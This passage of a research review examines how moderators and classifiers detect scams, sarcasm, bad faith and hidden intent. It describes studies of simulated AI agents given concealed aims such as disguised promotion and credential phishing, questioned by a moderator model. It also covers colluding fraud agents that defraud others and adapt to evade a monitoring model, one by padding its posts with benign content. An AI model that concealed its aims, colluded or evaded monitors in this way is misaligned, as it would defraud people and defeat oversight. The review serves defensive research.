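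### False alarms on honest conversations

Most of the harmless conversations in ConScamBench-278 came from general dialogue collections and had nothing to do with the situations scammers exploit. Adnan and colleagues therefore wrote 76 more that began like scams but were harmless, such as a genuine bank alert, a recruiter's message or a relative asking for help. Their system raised false alarms on five of them, or 6.6%. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 15%.

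Honest people who had contacted a wrong number caused the most trouble. They accounted for two of these five false alarms, though there were only ten such conversations, and for all four false alarms in the main benchmark. In those four, the person who had contacted the wrong number kept the conversation going, much as an honest newcomer does when writing to a stranger in the hope of making a friend.

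If 100 of every 10,000 conversations with strangers were scams, and the detector had the same recall as on the benchmark, it would catch about 98 of them. With a false positive rate of 6.6%, it would also raise about 650 false alarms, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. That level of accuracy might be acceptable for a private message advising the user to be careful with money, but it would be a poor basis for banning the sender.

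Developers can make a detector less likely to learn the setting instead of the fraud by matching scam and legitimate conversations more closely. *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (2026) pairs each scam with a legitimate conversation on the same topic, through the same channel and with similar surface features. Its detector updates its risk estimate with each new turn.

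Matching for length is just as important. The harmless conversations in ConScamBench-278 had a median of 8 messages and a maximum of 32, while a courtship can run to hundreds. Adnan and colleagues found no false alarms among the 36 harmless conversations with 15 or more messages, which is encouraging but doesn't show what would happen over several months. Suppose a detector checked a conversation every five messages and had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 9% of honest conversations of the median length in LoveFraud02. The real figure might be lower because successive checks cover much of the same text, but testing on short chats can't measure it.

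## Studies of performative behaviour: bad faith, irony and hidden agendas

Researchers can label a whole conversation a scam once the victim has lost money. Performative behaviour rarely leaves such proof, so researchers who study it rely on readers' judgements, on what writers say they meant, or on aims that the researchers themselves assign to the speakers. Classifiers have scored well against readers' judgements and much worse against the other two kinds of label.

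### Readers' judgements of bad faith

*In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) studied how people on X reply to news organisations and US government agencies. The researchers took 400 random replies to posts from 2024 with at least 100 comments each. Two coders labelled each reply as good or bad faith, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers dropped three replies that weren't in English. Of the remaining 397, 68% were labelled bad faith.

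They then gave OpenAI's ChatGPT their criteria, the original post and the reply. Its labels matched the final labels 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. Its precision for bad faith was 92% and its recall was 93%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT did as well as a human coder, but they compare its agreement with the final labels to the first two coders' agreement with each other, which was only 88% of replies (a kappa of 0.64). The final label matched both coders whenever they agreed. If the third coder sided with each of them about equally often when they disagreed, each would have matched the final label on about 94% of replies, somewhat more than ChatGPT did. This figure is biased in the coders' favour because they helped to set the labels, so ChatGPT's performance may still have been close to theirs.

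ChatGPT labelled 23 of the 126 good-faith replies (18%) as bad faith. On a forum where only 5% of replies were in bad faith, the same error rates would make about four in five of its bad-faith labels wrong.

Even perfect agreement with the coders would not reveal the speakers' aims. The criteria for bad faith included personal attacks, changing the subject, false statements and a sarcastic, dismissive or aggressive tone. Chen and colleagues give an example of bad faith in which a reply mocked the age of two NASA astronauts and suggested sending a nurse with them. The person who wrote it may sincerely have thought they were too old to fly. The comment "I only worry that this campaign will hurt the people it wants to help" is respectful and relevant, so it would meet several criteria for good faith whether a supporter or an opponent of the campaign wrote it.

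The labels therefore record whether a reply looks constructive. A platform could use them to decide which replies to show first, but not to find people who feign concern.

Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT label 31,283 replies. It labelled 81% of those from verified accounts as bad faith, compared with 72% of those from other accounts. They suggest that people on X often reply as a performance for their own followers. That may be right, but these labels can't be used to test it, because a sincere insult and a staged one would get the same label.

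10a Labs (2026) faced a similar problem in *When Agents Talk*, a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to post and reply by itself, following a human owner's instructions. The company used a language model to classify 228,684 posts, and it labelled 13% manipulative. When experts reviewed about 400 of the labels, they disagreed most often with the manipulative ones. 10a Labs warns that the labels reflect "content risk rather than verified intent".

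### Sarcasm labelled by its authors

Chen and colleagues listed sarcasm among the signs of bad faith, but readers often misjudge it. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users explained why each sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it without the sarcasm. A linguist then checked the explanations and rejected unclear ones. The final collection had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones.

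One of the sarcastic tweets thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh. The person who posted it explained that the writer had publicly accused them of lying about a flight to Singapore. Someone who hadn't been there could easily take the tweet as a compliment.

Oprea and Magdy showed some of the tweets to three readers each and took the majority view.

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none | Total |
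|---|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author meant none | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

The readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they thought were sarcastic were sincere. Their F1 was 0.62, while the best of seven programs scored 0.36. That program had scored 0.87 on an older collection that treated hashtags such as #sarcasm as proof of sarcasm. The size of the collection probably doesn't explain the drop, because another program scored 0.74 on an older set of just 1,832 tweets. Oprea and Magdy suspect that the older collections contained mostly obvious sarcasm.

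Later programs have done better than these. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to detect sarcasm in texts that their own writers had labelled. Forty-three teams entered the English part. The winner's F1 was 0.61, while a simple program based on BERT scored 0.35. The winning score is close to that of Oprea and Magdy's readers, but the test texts were different. A crowdsourcing platform had restricted the collection of people's own tweets, so the organisers asked people to write new texts for the test. People may write more obvious sarcasm on request than they normally do.

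General-purpose language models made a different mistake, flagging too many texts as sarcastic. *SarcasmBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored an F1 of 0.40 on author-labelled texts, or 0.52 when its instructions included two examples. With the examples, it found 90% of the sarcastic texts, but only 37% of the texts it flagged were sarcastic. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, flagged almost everything as sarcastic without examples. A platform that relied on either model and treated sarcasm as evidence of bad faith would have wrongly suspected many sincere people.

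Newer models find almost all the sarcasm in at least one difficult set. The 15 highest-ranked models in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) found between 94% and 100% of the posts in a set called "hard-sarcasm". But these figures measure only recall, and on different posts, so they don't show whether the models would still wrongly label sincere tweets like those that misled Oprea and Magdy's readers as sarcastic.

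A detector that learns from readers' labels may also transfer poorly to authors' labels. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, trained three small language models on several collections, two of them from Twitter. The tweets' authors had labelled one of these, and linguistics students had labelled the other. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.78 when trained and tested on the same Twitter collection, but only between 0.43 and 0.55 when trained on one and tested on the other. The source of the labels may not be the only reason for the drop. The creators of the students' collection had used hashtags to find tweets, and half of its tweets were ironic, compared with 14% in the authors' collection.

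Readers have similar trouble with emotions. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their own posts expressed. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race matched these labels with an average F1 of 0.32. Readers from other groups scored 0.28, and language models scored 0.40.

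The models had the same precision as the readers who resembled the authors (0.38) but much higher recall (0.50 compared with 0.29), so they did better mainly by finding more of the emotions that authors reported. These scores don't measure how well anyone can detect a hidden aim, because choosing among 27 emotions is harder than answering a yes-or-no question and emotions are different from purposes. They do show that a language model can come closer than human readers to what authors say about themselves. If readers' judgements were the ground truth, the extra emotions the models found would be scored as errors.

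The people whose writing was studied had little reason to lie about their sarcasm or feelings, but someone who feigns concern is unlikely to admit it in a survey.

### Agents with assigned aims

If an experimenter gives speakers their aims, nobody has to confess. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, did this with simulated agents based on communities on Moltbook. Some agents had honest instructions to take part in the discussion. Others had one of four hidden aims:

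- to promote a product without seeming to
- to push a political or ideological position while sounding even-handed
- to coax others into revealing passwords or other sensitive details, or into doing something for the agent
- to post irrelevant offers and links while sounding helpful.

GPT-5 wrote the instructions for each agent, and GPT-5.1 checked that they matched the intended aim. Three small language models then played the agents and wrote the posts and comments. The resulting dataset, Molt-Intent, records each agent's real aim because the researchers chose it. A separate copy of Qwen3-8B, one of the three small models, acted as the moderator and was not given the agents' instructions.

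The researchers' system, Bot-Mod, first has the moderator model read a post and give a probability to each of the five possible aims. The model's probabilities are too extreme, so Bot-Mod raises each one to the power 1/7.86 and rescales them to add up to 1, which makes it easier for later evidence to change them. If there were only two possible aims and the model gave them 98% and 2%, this step would change the figures to about 62% and 38%.

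Bot-Mod next asks the agent up to three questions. The first is about how the agent works, such as how it chooses where to post. The second asks for links and discussion threads that someone could check. The third is an accusation, which tells the agent that it seems to be serving a goal outside the discussion and invites it to explain why that is wrong. All three techniques come from research on interviewing people.

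After each answer, Bot-Mod estimates how well each aim would explain it. It gives the moderator model five sets of instructions in turn, one for each aim, and measures how probable the agent's actual answer would be under each set. It then updates the probability of each aim:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(15.4 × (L − B))

L is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (words and parts of words) under the instructions for that aim. B is the average for typical answers to the same type of question under the same instructions. Subtracting B corrects for instructions that make almost any answer look more probable. The symbol ∝ means that Bot-Mod rescales the results so that the five probabilities add up to 1.

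This is a version of Bayes' rule in which a language model estimates the likelihoods. The researchers fitted the number 15.4 to their training data, and it makes every answer count as about 15 tokens' worth of evidence, however long the answer is. Without such a limit, Bot-Mod would count every token in a long answer as fresh evidence and become far too confident.

As a simplified example, suppose there are only two possible aims, and after reading a post Bot-Mod assigns a probability of 60% to honest participation and 40% to disguised promotion. For the agent's first answer, L − B is 0.02 for honest participation and 0.06 for promotion, which makes the exponential about 1.36 and 2.52 respectively. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.82 and 1.01, so the probability of promotion rises to 55%. If the next two answers favoured promotion by the same amount, it would rise to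 70% and then 81%.

Bot-Mod flags an agent if the probabilities of the four hidden aims add up to at least 50%. It stops questioning early if its confidence either way reaches 98%, but this happened with only about one agent in ten.

### What questioning added

Al-Lawati and colleagues measured performance with a composite F1, which gives a weight of 0.7 to detecting that an agent has a hidden aim and 0.3 to naming the right one. They tested Bot-Mod in the seven communities they had used to adjust it and in six unfamiliar ones. For comparison, they had the same moderator model read only the content. In another version, the model judged the content together with Bot-Mod's questions and the agent's answers, and named the most likely aim directly.

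| Communities | Method | Composite F1 | Hidden aims detected | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Content only | 0.601 | 50% | 6% |
| Familiar | Judge with answers | 0.655 | 64% | 14% |
| Familiar | Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 67% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar | Content only | 0.600 | 54% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar | Judge with answers | 0.661 | 70% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar | Bot-Mod | 0.684 | 58% | 7% |

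With its threshold adjusted to flag as few honest agents in familiar communities as the content-only method did, Bot-Mod would still have detected 60% of the hidden aims, compared with 50% for the content-only method. Its better results therefore didn't come just from flagging more agents. The questions helped most with comments, which gave the moderator less to read than posts did, averaging about 80 words compared with nearly 190.

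In unfamiliar communities, Bot-Mod's small lead over the judge in composite F1 could be due to chance. The judge detected more hidden aims but flagged about twice as many honest agents. Much of the benefit there seems to have come from simply having the answers, while Bot-Mod's way of scoring them mainly prevented false alarms.

The choice of questions also mattered. When Bot-Mod used random questions, its composite F1 was 0.64 in familiar communities and 0.60 in unfamiliar ones, hardly better than with no questions. The accusation and the question about how the agent works contributed the most. Leaving out the request for links and threads changed the score by less than 0.01. But Bot-Mod scored only the wording of the answers and didn't open the links, so a moderator who did open them might learn much more from them.

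Al-Lawati and colleagues also tested Bot-Mod, without readjusting it, on simulated LinkedIn conversations in which a supposed recruiter, journalist or funding officer might be trying to extract private information. Its F1 for detecting an attacker was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for reading the content alone. This is some evidence that Bot-Mod works beyond Moltbook, although the same three small models simulated the attackers.

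Spam was the hardest aim to identify. Bot-Mod labelled only 30% of spam agents as spam in familiar communities and 21% in unfamiliar ones. None of the main methods it was compared with exceeded 7%, though they flagged about half of the spam agents as having some other aim. A spam agent that follows its instructions to sound helpful can write a single post that looks like an honest contribution or a subtle advertisement. Repetition would reveal the spam, but Bot-Mod sees only one post or comment and the agent's answers about it. 10a Labs examined when accounts posted on the real Moltbook and found two spam campaigns that published thousands of posts in short bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute, a pattern that can be detected without questioning any agent.

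Hidden aims were also far more common in the test than they probably are on most platforms. Agents with hidden aims produced about 43% of the items from familiar communities. If only 100 of every 10,000 agents had a hidden aim, the same error rates would result in about 67 correct flags and 900 wrong ones.

The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the moderator model. With Mistral-7B instead of Qwen3-8B, Bot-Mod's composite F1 was slightly higher (0.738 in familiar communities and 0.712 in unfamiliar ones), but it flagged 35% and 40% of honest agents, respectively. A high composite score can therefore hide a false-alarm rate too high for platforms to accept.

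All the moderator models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Qwen3-8B scored 0.60 from reading content alone, and a leading model might notice clues in the same posts that it missed. Even Qwen3-8B detected half of the hidden aims from one post or comment, although the agents had instructions to conceal them. The agents were imperfect imitators, so the experiment doesn't show that nobody can tell intent from a text. Questions gave a weak model useful evidence, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would help a strong one.

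### Whether questioning would work on people

Bot-Mod's agents answered every question, but people can ignore a moderator, reply a week later or leave in annoyance. Silence would be poor evidence of a hidden aim, because many honest people don't return to what they have posted. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which Reddit posters took part in only about 30% to 40% of their own threads.

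Agents on the real Moltbook are even less like people in this respect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of those who posted there never returned to their own threads. By default, the agents download a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carry it out. Their behaviour changed as soon as the checklist did, but they mostly ignored general advice, such as to stay on topic. An agent may likewise answer a moderator because the question is in front of it, whereas a person also thinks about who is asking and what might happen next.

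Bot-Mod's scoring may transfer to people less well than its questions. The scoring assumes that a language model instructed to pursue a certain aim will assign a higher probability to an answer if the speaker really has that aim. The experiment was unusually favourable to this assumption because the agents were also language models following short written instructions, with aims from the same list of five. People write in more varied ways and often have several motives. Someone who recommends a friend's product may want to help both the reader and the friend, and neither "honest participation" nor "disguised promotion" describes that well.

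Questioning also burdens honest people. The accusation was one of Bot-Mod's most useful questions, but a newcomer accused after their first post might never post again. A platform could limit the damage by questioning only people it already had other evidence against. That would also raise the share of correct flags, because hidden aims would be more common among those it questioned.

Questioning people probably works best when a moderator can check the answers. If a moderator asked the sender of the Lisbon message where they lived before, a scammer might answer as smoothly as a real newcomer, but the moderator would have another detail to check.

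Such a question is harder to find for someone who feigns concern about a campaign. A moderator could ask what change would settle the worry, but a sincere supporter and an opponent might both suggest one, and no record would show which of them meant it.

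## Experiments with intent labels, written rules and account behaviour

Few platforms could ask every commenter whose intent is unclear what they meant, so researchers have also tried to improve the classifier itself. Some train it to label the writer's intent before it judges the text. Others give it the written rule or the posting account's record. Only the account's record adds evidence that the message lacks, while intent labels and written rules can at most help the classifier make better use of the message's words.

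### Training a classifier to state the intent

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a safety classifier does better if it first works out what a chatbot's user wants. The researchers started from WildGuardMix, the collection of prompts behind the guard model WildGuard. They had three small classifiers estimate how likely each prompt was to be harmful, and kept the prompts whose average estimate was between 35% and 65%. WildGuardMix labels about 70% of these hard prompts as adversarial, meaning they try to get round a chatbot's safeguards, for example with a cover story.

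Six university students then wrote one sentence on what the user wanted from each prompt and rated the prompt's harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. The dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. One prompt asks the chatbot to play a sharpshooter in a dystopian future, then asks for advice on hitting targets in PUBG, a video game. The annotator wrote that the user wanted tips on aiming in a game and rated the prompt completely safe. Another prompt describes a study of humour and asks for a comedy sketch that only seems to be about refugees. The annotator summarised this as a request for a comedy script about refugees and leaned towards rating it harmful.

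A classifier trained on AIMS follows the same steps, reading the prompt, writing a sentence about the intent and then giving a verdict that can depend on that sentence. Ferrao and colleagues compared this with training on the verdicts alone, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The average F1 for harmful prompts on two validation sets was as follows.

| | Verdict only | Intent, then verdict |
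|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.631 | 0.670 |
| Training on AIMS | 0.668 | 0.750 |

Training on verdicts alone raised F1 by about 0.04, and training on intents and verdicts raised it by 0.08. This is the paper's most direct evidence that intent labels help. But it comes from one small model, and the researchers used the same two validation sets to choose the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model.

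They also tried three more elaborate training methods. Preference learning trains the model to make the annotator's answer more probable relative to a mistaken answer it produced earlier. The best version raised the average F1 on five other benchmarks from 0.792 to 0.812. However, the researchers had picked that model from ten training runs by its validation score, and the average over all ten was only 0.795.

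In distillation, a large model writes explanations of the correct verdicts and a smaller model learns to reproduce them. The smaller model scored 0.800 with WildGuardMix's original labels. Using the students' verdicts instead, which differed from the original labels on about 28% of prompts, raised the score to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822, so half of the improvement came from new verdicts on the same prompts.

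The most successful method was reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each prompt 16 times and training favours the answers that earn the highest reward:

reward = format × label × length × intent

The label term is 0 when the verdict is wrong, so the model gets no reward for a good description of the intent unless its verdict is right. Another language model sets the intent term by comparing the description with the annotator's. In a simpler version, the model still had to state an intent, but its reward depended only on the format and the verdict. The F1 scores on the five benchmarks were as follows.

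| Model | WildGuardTest | XSTest | AEGIS 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.762 | 0.904 | 0.800 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.749 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to copy intents and verdicts | 0.856 | 0.908 | 0.803 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.833 | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for verdicts and intents | 0.863 | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.743 | 0.809 | 0.836 |
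| Nemotron Safety 4B, a guard model | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 0.815 |

Training on 1,275 prompts brought a small model level with GPT-5.4 or slightly ahead of it, which is impressive, although OpenAI has since released stronger models. The reward for intents helped most on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, and on ToxicChat, which comes from real chatbot conversations, but it lowered scores on two other benchmarks. The table includes no model that learned from verdicts without stating an intent, so it can't show how much of the overall gain is due to the intents.

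The model trained to copy intents and verdicts missed many harmful prompts because its description of the intent repeated the user's cover story. On ToxicChat, it also flagged harmless requests that contained alarming words. Reinforcement learning corrected 71 of those false alarms. In six of them, the earlier model had already described the intent correctly, in much the same way as the later model, but still flagged the prompt because of its vocabulary.

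These results support the claim that developers never trained classifiers to look for intent, at least where the text reveals the purpose behind a disguise. They have little bearing on purposes the text doesn't reveal. Ferrao and colleagues told annotators to infer intent from the prompt alone and not to assume any motive the text didn't support. Even so, the annotators reached a kappa of only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful. The low agreement is unsurprising because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, but it means that the ground truth is uncertain.

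"Intent" in AIMS also means what the user wants the chatbot to produce, whatever they plan to do with it. If someone asks for a friendly first message to a stranger who has posted photos of Lisbon, an annotator would write "get a friendly opening message". That label is accurate whether the user is a newcomer or a scammer. Training on such labels helps a classifier interpret the words but gives it no new evidence about the person who wrote them.

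### Giving a language model the rule

A platform can also describe the violation to a general-purpose language model instead of training a classifier. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models apply the rule they are given. They wrote three criteria. The first prohibits prominent offensive wording, the second prohibits content whose author shows a harmful aim or attitude, and the third prohibits practical instructions for doing harm. Four models judged the same texts under each criterion in turn.

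Most moderation datasets merge these questions into one label, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features and used fixed formulas to turn the scores into labels. A text broke the intent criterion if it met all three of these conditions:

harm > 3, approval > 3, approval − neutrality > 2

The harm score measures how much the text concerns a harmful subject, the approval score measures how strongly the author endorses or urges it, and the neutrality score measures how far the author is reporting, quoting or criticising. For example, a news report about a threat might score 8 for harm, 1 for approval and 9 for neutrality, and would pass, while a post urging people to carry out the threat might score 8, 9 and 0, and would fail. Five researchers also labelled 200 of the texts by hand, and their majority label matched the formula's intent label 84% of the time.

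The models' recall under the intent criterion varied greatly between datasets.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 30% | 80% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 38% | 90% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 67% | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 67% | 84% | 87% |

Under the wording criterion, by contrast, recall was between 79% and 96% for every model and dataset. But the models also flagged many texts that the criterion was meant to allow, such as those with mild, joking or quoted bad language.

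The lowest figures for intent may exaggerate the problem. On Civil Comments, Gemini's verdicts were right 92% of the time and its recall was 25%, which implies that at most about 11% of the comments were labelled as breaking the intent criterion. If GPT-4.1's scores had wrongly put even 3% of all comments in that group, more than a quarter of the group would be harmless, and a model would be right to let those comments through. Gemini and GPT-5.2 may also have read the criterion more strictly than the formula did.

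Changing the criterion changed the models' verdicts, but not reliably. Where the wording and intent criteria called for different verdicts, GPT-5.2 got both right for 74% of the Civil Comments texts and 78% of the X-Sensitive ones, but only 41% and 55% in the other two datasets. Models had more trouble separating intent from instructions. When those two criteria conflicted, models got both right for between 6% and 53% of texts. For example, the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses a harmful aim without giving instructions, but Llama flagged it under both criteria.

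A platform therefore can't assume that a model's verdict follows from the rule in its prompt. It can check by running the same posts under two rules that should lead to different verdicts. But this experiment covered only aims and attitudes that a text expresses, so a comment that feigns concern would pass the intent criterion as easily as a sincere one.

Similar cases can help a model apply a rule. Lu, Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to recall comparable posts, derive a rule from them and judge the new post. The model's F1 was 89.2 out of 100, compared with 83.9 after training without explicit rules. It scored 84.7 when the rules came from only the post being judged, so most of the gain came from the comparisons and how the researchers combined them with training. The model sorted posts into categories such as violence, gambling and bias, none of which requires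 knowledge of a hidden aim.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe problems with using language models for moderation that better accuracy would not solve. A moderator's rule is only one of the instructions a model receives, and the developer's instructions normally take priority. Volunteer moderators also learn about their community by discussing difficult cases and revising the rules. If they hand this work to a model, they may lose that knowledge and start wording their rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human moderators.

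They offer an argument but no measurements, so it is unclear how much communities lose in practice. But the point about local knowledge is particularly relevant to bad faith. A volunteer may remember that a member has asked the same innocent question in ten threads and ignored every answer. A prompt that contains only the rule and the latest comment omits that history.

### Text and behaviour in fake reviews

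Researchers who study fake reviews have long compared what reviewers write with how they behave. Ott et al. (2011) paid online workers a dollar per review to write 400 favourable reviews of Chicago hotels, and added 400 reviews from Tripadvisor. A program that used mainly words and pairs of words told the two groups apart with nearly 90% accuracy, while human judges did little better than chance.

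In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) tried the same approach on reviews that Yelp's filter had either hidden as suspicious or left in place. Accuracy was 68% for favourable reviews of popular hotels, the closest match to the earlier experiment, compared with 89% on the commissioned reviews. A program trained on the commissioned reviews was right only 53% to 55% of the time when it judged Yelp's.

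The paid workers were probably poor imitators, and the earlier program seems to have learned mostly to recognise their poor imitations. They knew little about the hotels and had no stake in being convincing, so their vocabulary differed noticeably from that of real guests. In contrast, the reviews that Yelp hid used much the same words as other reviews, apart from a few that they overused, such as "us", "price" and "feel".

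Mukherjee and colleagues then added five facts about each reviewer's past behaviour: the most reviews they had posted in a day, the share that were positive, their average length, how far their ratings differed from other people's, and how similar their reviews were to one another. Three quarters of the people whose reviews Yelp had hidden had posted at least six reviews in one day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three. Accuracy on test sets where half of the reviews were hidden ones was as follows.

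| What the program used | Hotels | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Words and pairs of words | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| The reviewer's behaviour | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 84.8% | 86.1% |

A serious weakness of this comparison is that it treats the verdicts of Yelp's secret filter as ground truth. If the filter relies on behaviour, as Mukherjee and colleagues suspect, a program that uses behaviour will match it whether or not the hidden reviews are fake. The researchers argue, plausibly, that honest people seldom behave in these ways, but that doesn't show that any particular review is fake. Their results are better evidence of how Yelp's filter works than of how well behaviour reveals deception.

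The balanced test sets also make the program's flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. Yelp had hidden only about 14% of the restaurant reviews. With that proportion and the same error rates, fewer than half of the reviews the program flagged would be ones Yelp had hidden.

Later studies had similar results. *Fact or Factitious?* (2020) reports that using information about reviewers improved on a strong classifier that used only text. Language models have since made it much easier to write a convincing fake. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, and language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews, while the models tended to classify reviews as real.

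Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy checks that the reviewer bought the product. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since it shows that the text is a poor guide but doesn't test any such check. It also labels reviews by who or what wrote them, which isn't quite the same as whether they are deceptive. An honest customer may use a chatbot to describe a real experience, and a paid reviewer may write without one. Proof of purchase would help in both cases, although a seller could still refund a customer in return for praise.

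### Acting on posts and acting on accounts

Once a platform suspects fraud, it can act on the message or on the account behind it. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches in a simulated social network of 100 honest agents and 10 fraudulent ones, each run by a language model. The fraudulent agents tried to get the honest ones to transfer money, and could post in public, send private messages and plan together.

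In one test, the researchers put warnings on all the fraudulent agents' public posts halfway through the run and added safety warnings to their private chats. In another, a language model read each agent's public posts and comments, gave the agent a risk score between 0 and 1, and banned agents that scored above a threshold. The table shows the share of honest agents that lost money.

| Model behind the fraudulent agents | No action | Warnings | Account bans |
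|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% | 8% | 2% |

Bans seem to work much better than warnings, but the tests differ in both the target (accounts or posts) and the action taken. A warning leaves the post visible and the account active, while a ban stops the agent altogether. To find out whether it is better to judge posts or accounts, the researchers would have needed to remove fraudulent posts in one test and fraudulent accounts in the other. The comparison favoured warnings in one respect, because the researchers already knew which posts were fraudulent, while the monitoring model had to work out which agents to ban.

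The effect of the warnings may also be due to chance. With 100 honest agents, a fall from 15% to 10% means five fewer victims. In other parts of the paper, the same models in the same numbers defrauded 11% and 12% of honest agents with no intervention. The fall to 3% is harder to explain by chance.

The monitoring model caught about 75% of the DeepSeek-V3 agents and banned no honest ones. When the surviving agents could study what led to each ban and adapt, the share caught fell from about 90% to 75% over repeated rounds, still with no wrongful bans. One agent escaped by posting mostly about art and charity, with occasional urgent requests for money and an advertisement for a get-rich-quick course. The monitor recorded the inconsistency but classified the agent as benign. A long record is therefore weaker evidence if a fraudster can easily fill it with ordinary posts.

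A precision of 100% in a small simulation is also weak evidence of high precision on a large platform. The researchers found no wrongful bans in ten runs. If each run had 100 honest agents, that would be no errors in about 1,000 chances, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.3%. On the earlier invented platform with 1,000 fraudulent accounts and 999,000 honest ones, that rate would mean roughly 3,000 wrongful bans alongside 745 correct ones.

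Honest agents could also protect one another. When Ren and colleagues instructed all of them to share warnings about fraud, the proportion that lost money to DeepSeek-V3 agents fell from 15% to 2%, and the benefit was nearly as large when only half took part. People may be less diligent about warning others than instructed agents are, and victims are often ashamed to speak. But such warnings describe what the sender did to someone else, which is evidence no classifier has when a fraud begins.

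### The costs of using account records

The most obvious drawback of using account behaviour is the loss of privacy. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Yelp could draw on IP addresses, locations, mouse movements, clicks and links between friends. A company that collects this data to catch fake reviews also builds a detailed record of its honest customers. However, the five facts that Mukherjee and colleagues used came from public reviews, and the monitor in the fraud simulation read only public posts. A platform could start with public information and look at private data only when it has grounds for suspicion. This works less well for romance-baiting scams, because most of the evidence is in private chats, and detectors do far better there with the whole conversation than with single messages.

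People with no record of past activity are at a disadvantage. Mukherjee and colleagues' hotel sample had 5,678 reviews by 5,124 people, so at least 89% of the reviewers had written only one of them. Some may have reviewed other businesses, but a platform can't measure how similar a person's reviews are if there is only one. It must then either ignore behaviour or treat being new as suspicious.

Being new is weak evidence that an account is fraudulent, even if scammers' accounts are usually new. Suppose that on the invented platform 60% of fraudulent accounts and 5% of honest ones are less than a month old. The platform would then have 600 new fraudulent accounts and 49,950 new honest ones, so only 1.2% of new accounts would be fraudulent. The other 98.8% would include the person who really has just moved and joined a network to meet people. Temporarily limiting how many strangers a new account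 can contact would burden that person much less than a ban.

Evidence from connections can also implicate the wrong people. In the fraud simulation, the agents running on DeepSeek-R1, the most successful model, often helped one another. About 15% of their posts received a comment from an accomplice, and 41% of the victims they contacted privately heard from at least two of the agents. This coordination might expose a whole group after the platform catches one member. But a scammer also has many connections to victims, whom the platform could mistake for accomplices.

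Suppose a platform bans an account that had exchanged messages with nine accomplices and with 91 people who had simply answered its opening message. If the platform punished everyone who had exchanged messages with the account, 91 of those 100 people would be innocent, and some would be victims. Shared IP addresses cause a similar problem, since everyone in a student residence may have the same one. A platform needs evidence that separates accomplices from victims, such as a script or payment details that several accounts share.

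### Asking users their purpose

A platform could avoid some of this data collection by asking people what they are trying to do, as Wang and colleagues propose. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a system in which volunteer moderators write rules that check a draft while the user is still typing. A rule can show the user a message or prevent them from posting, for example if the title of a question has no question mark. A community could use the same system to ask about purpose only when a draft contains a slur or a link to a shop, so most people would never have to answer.

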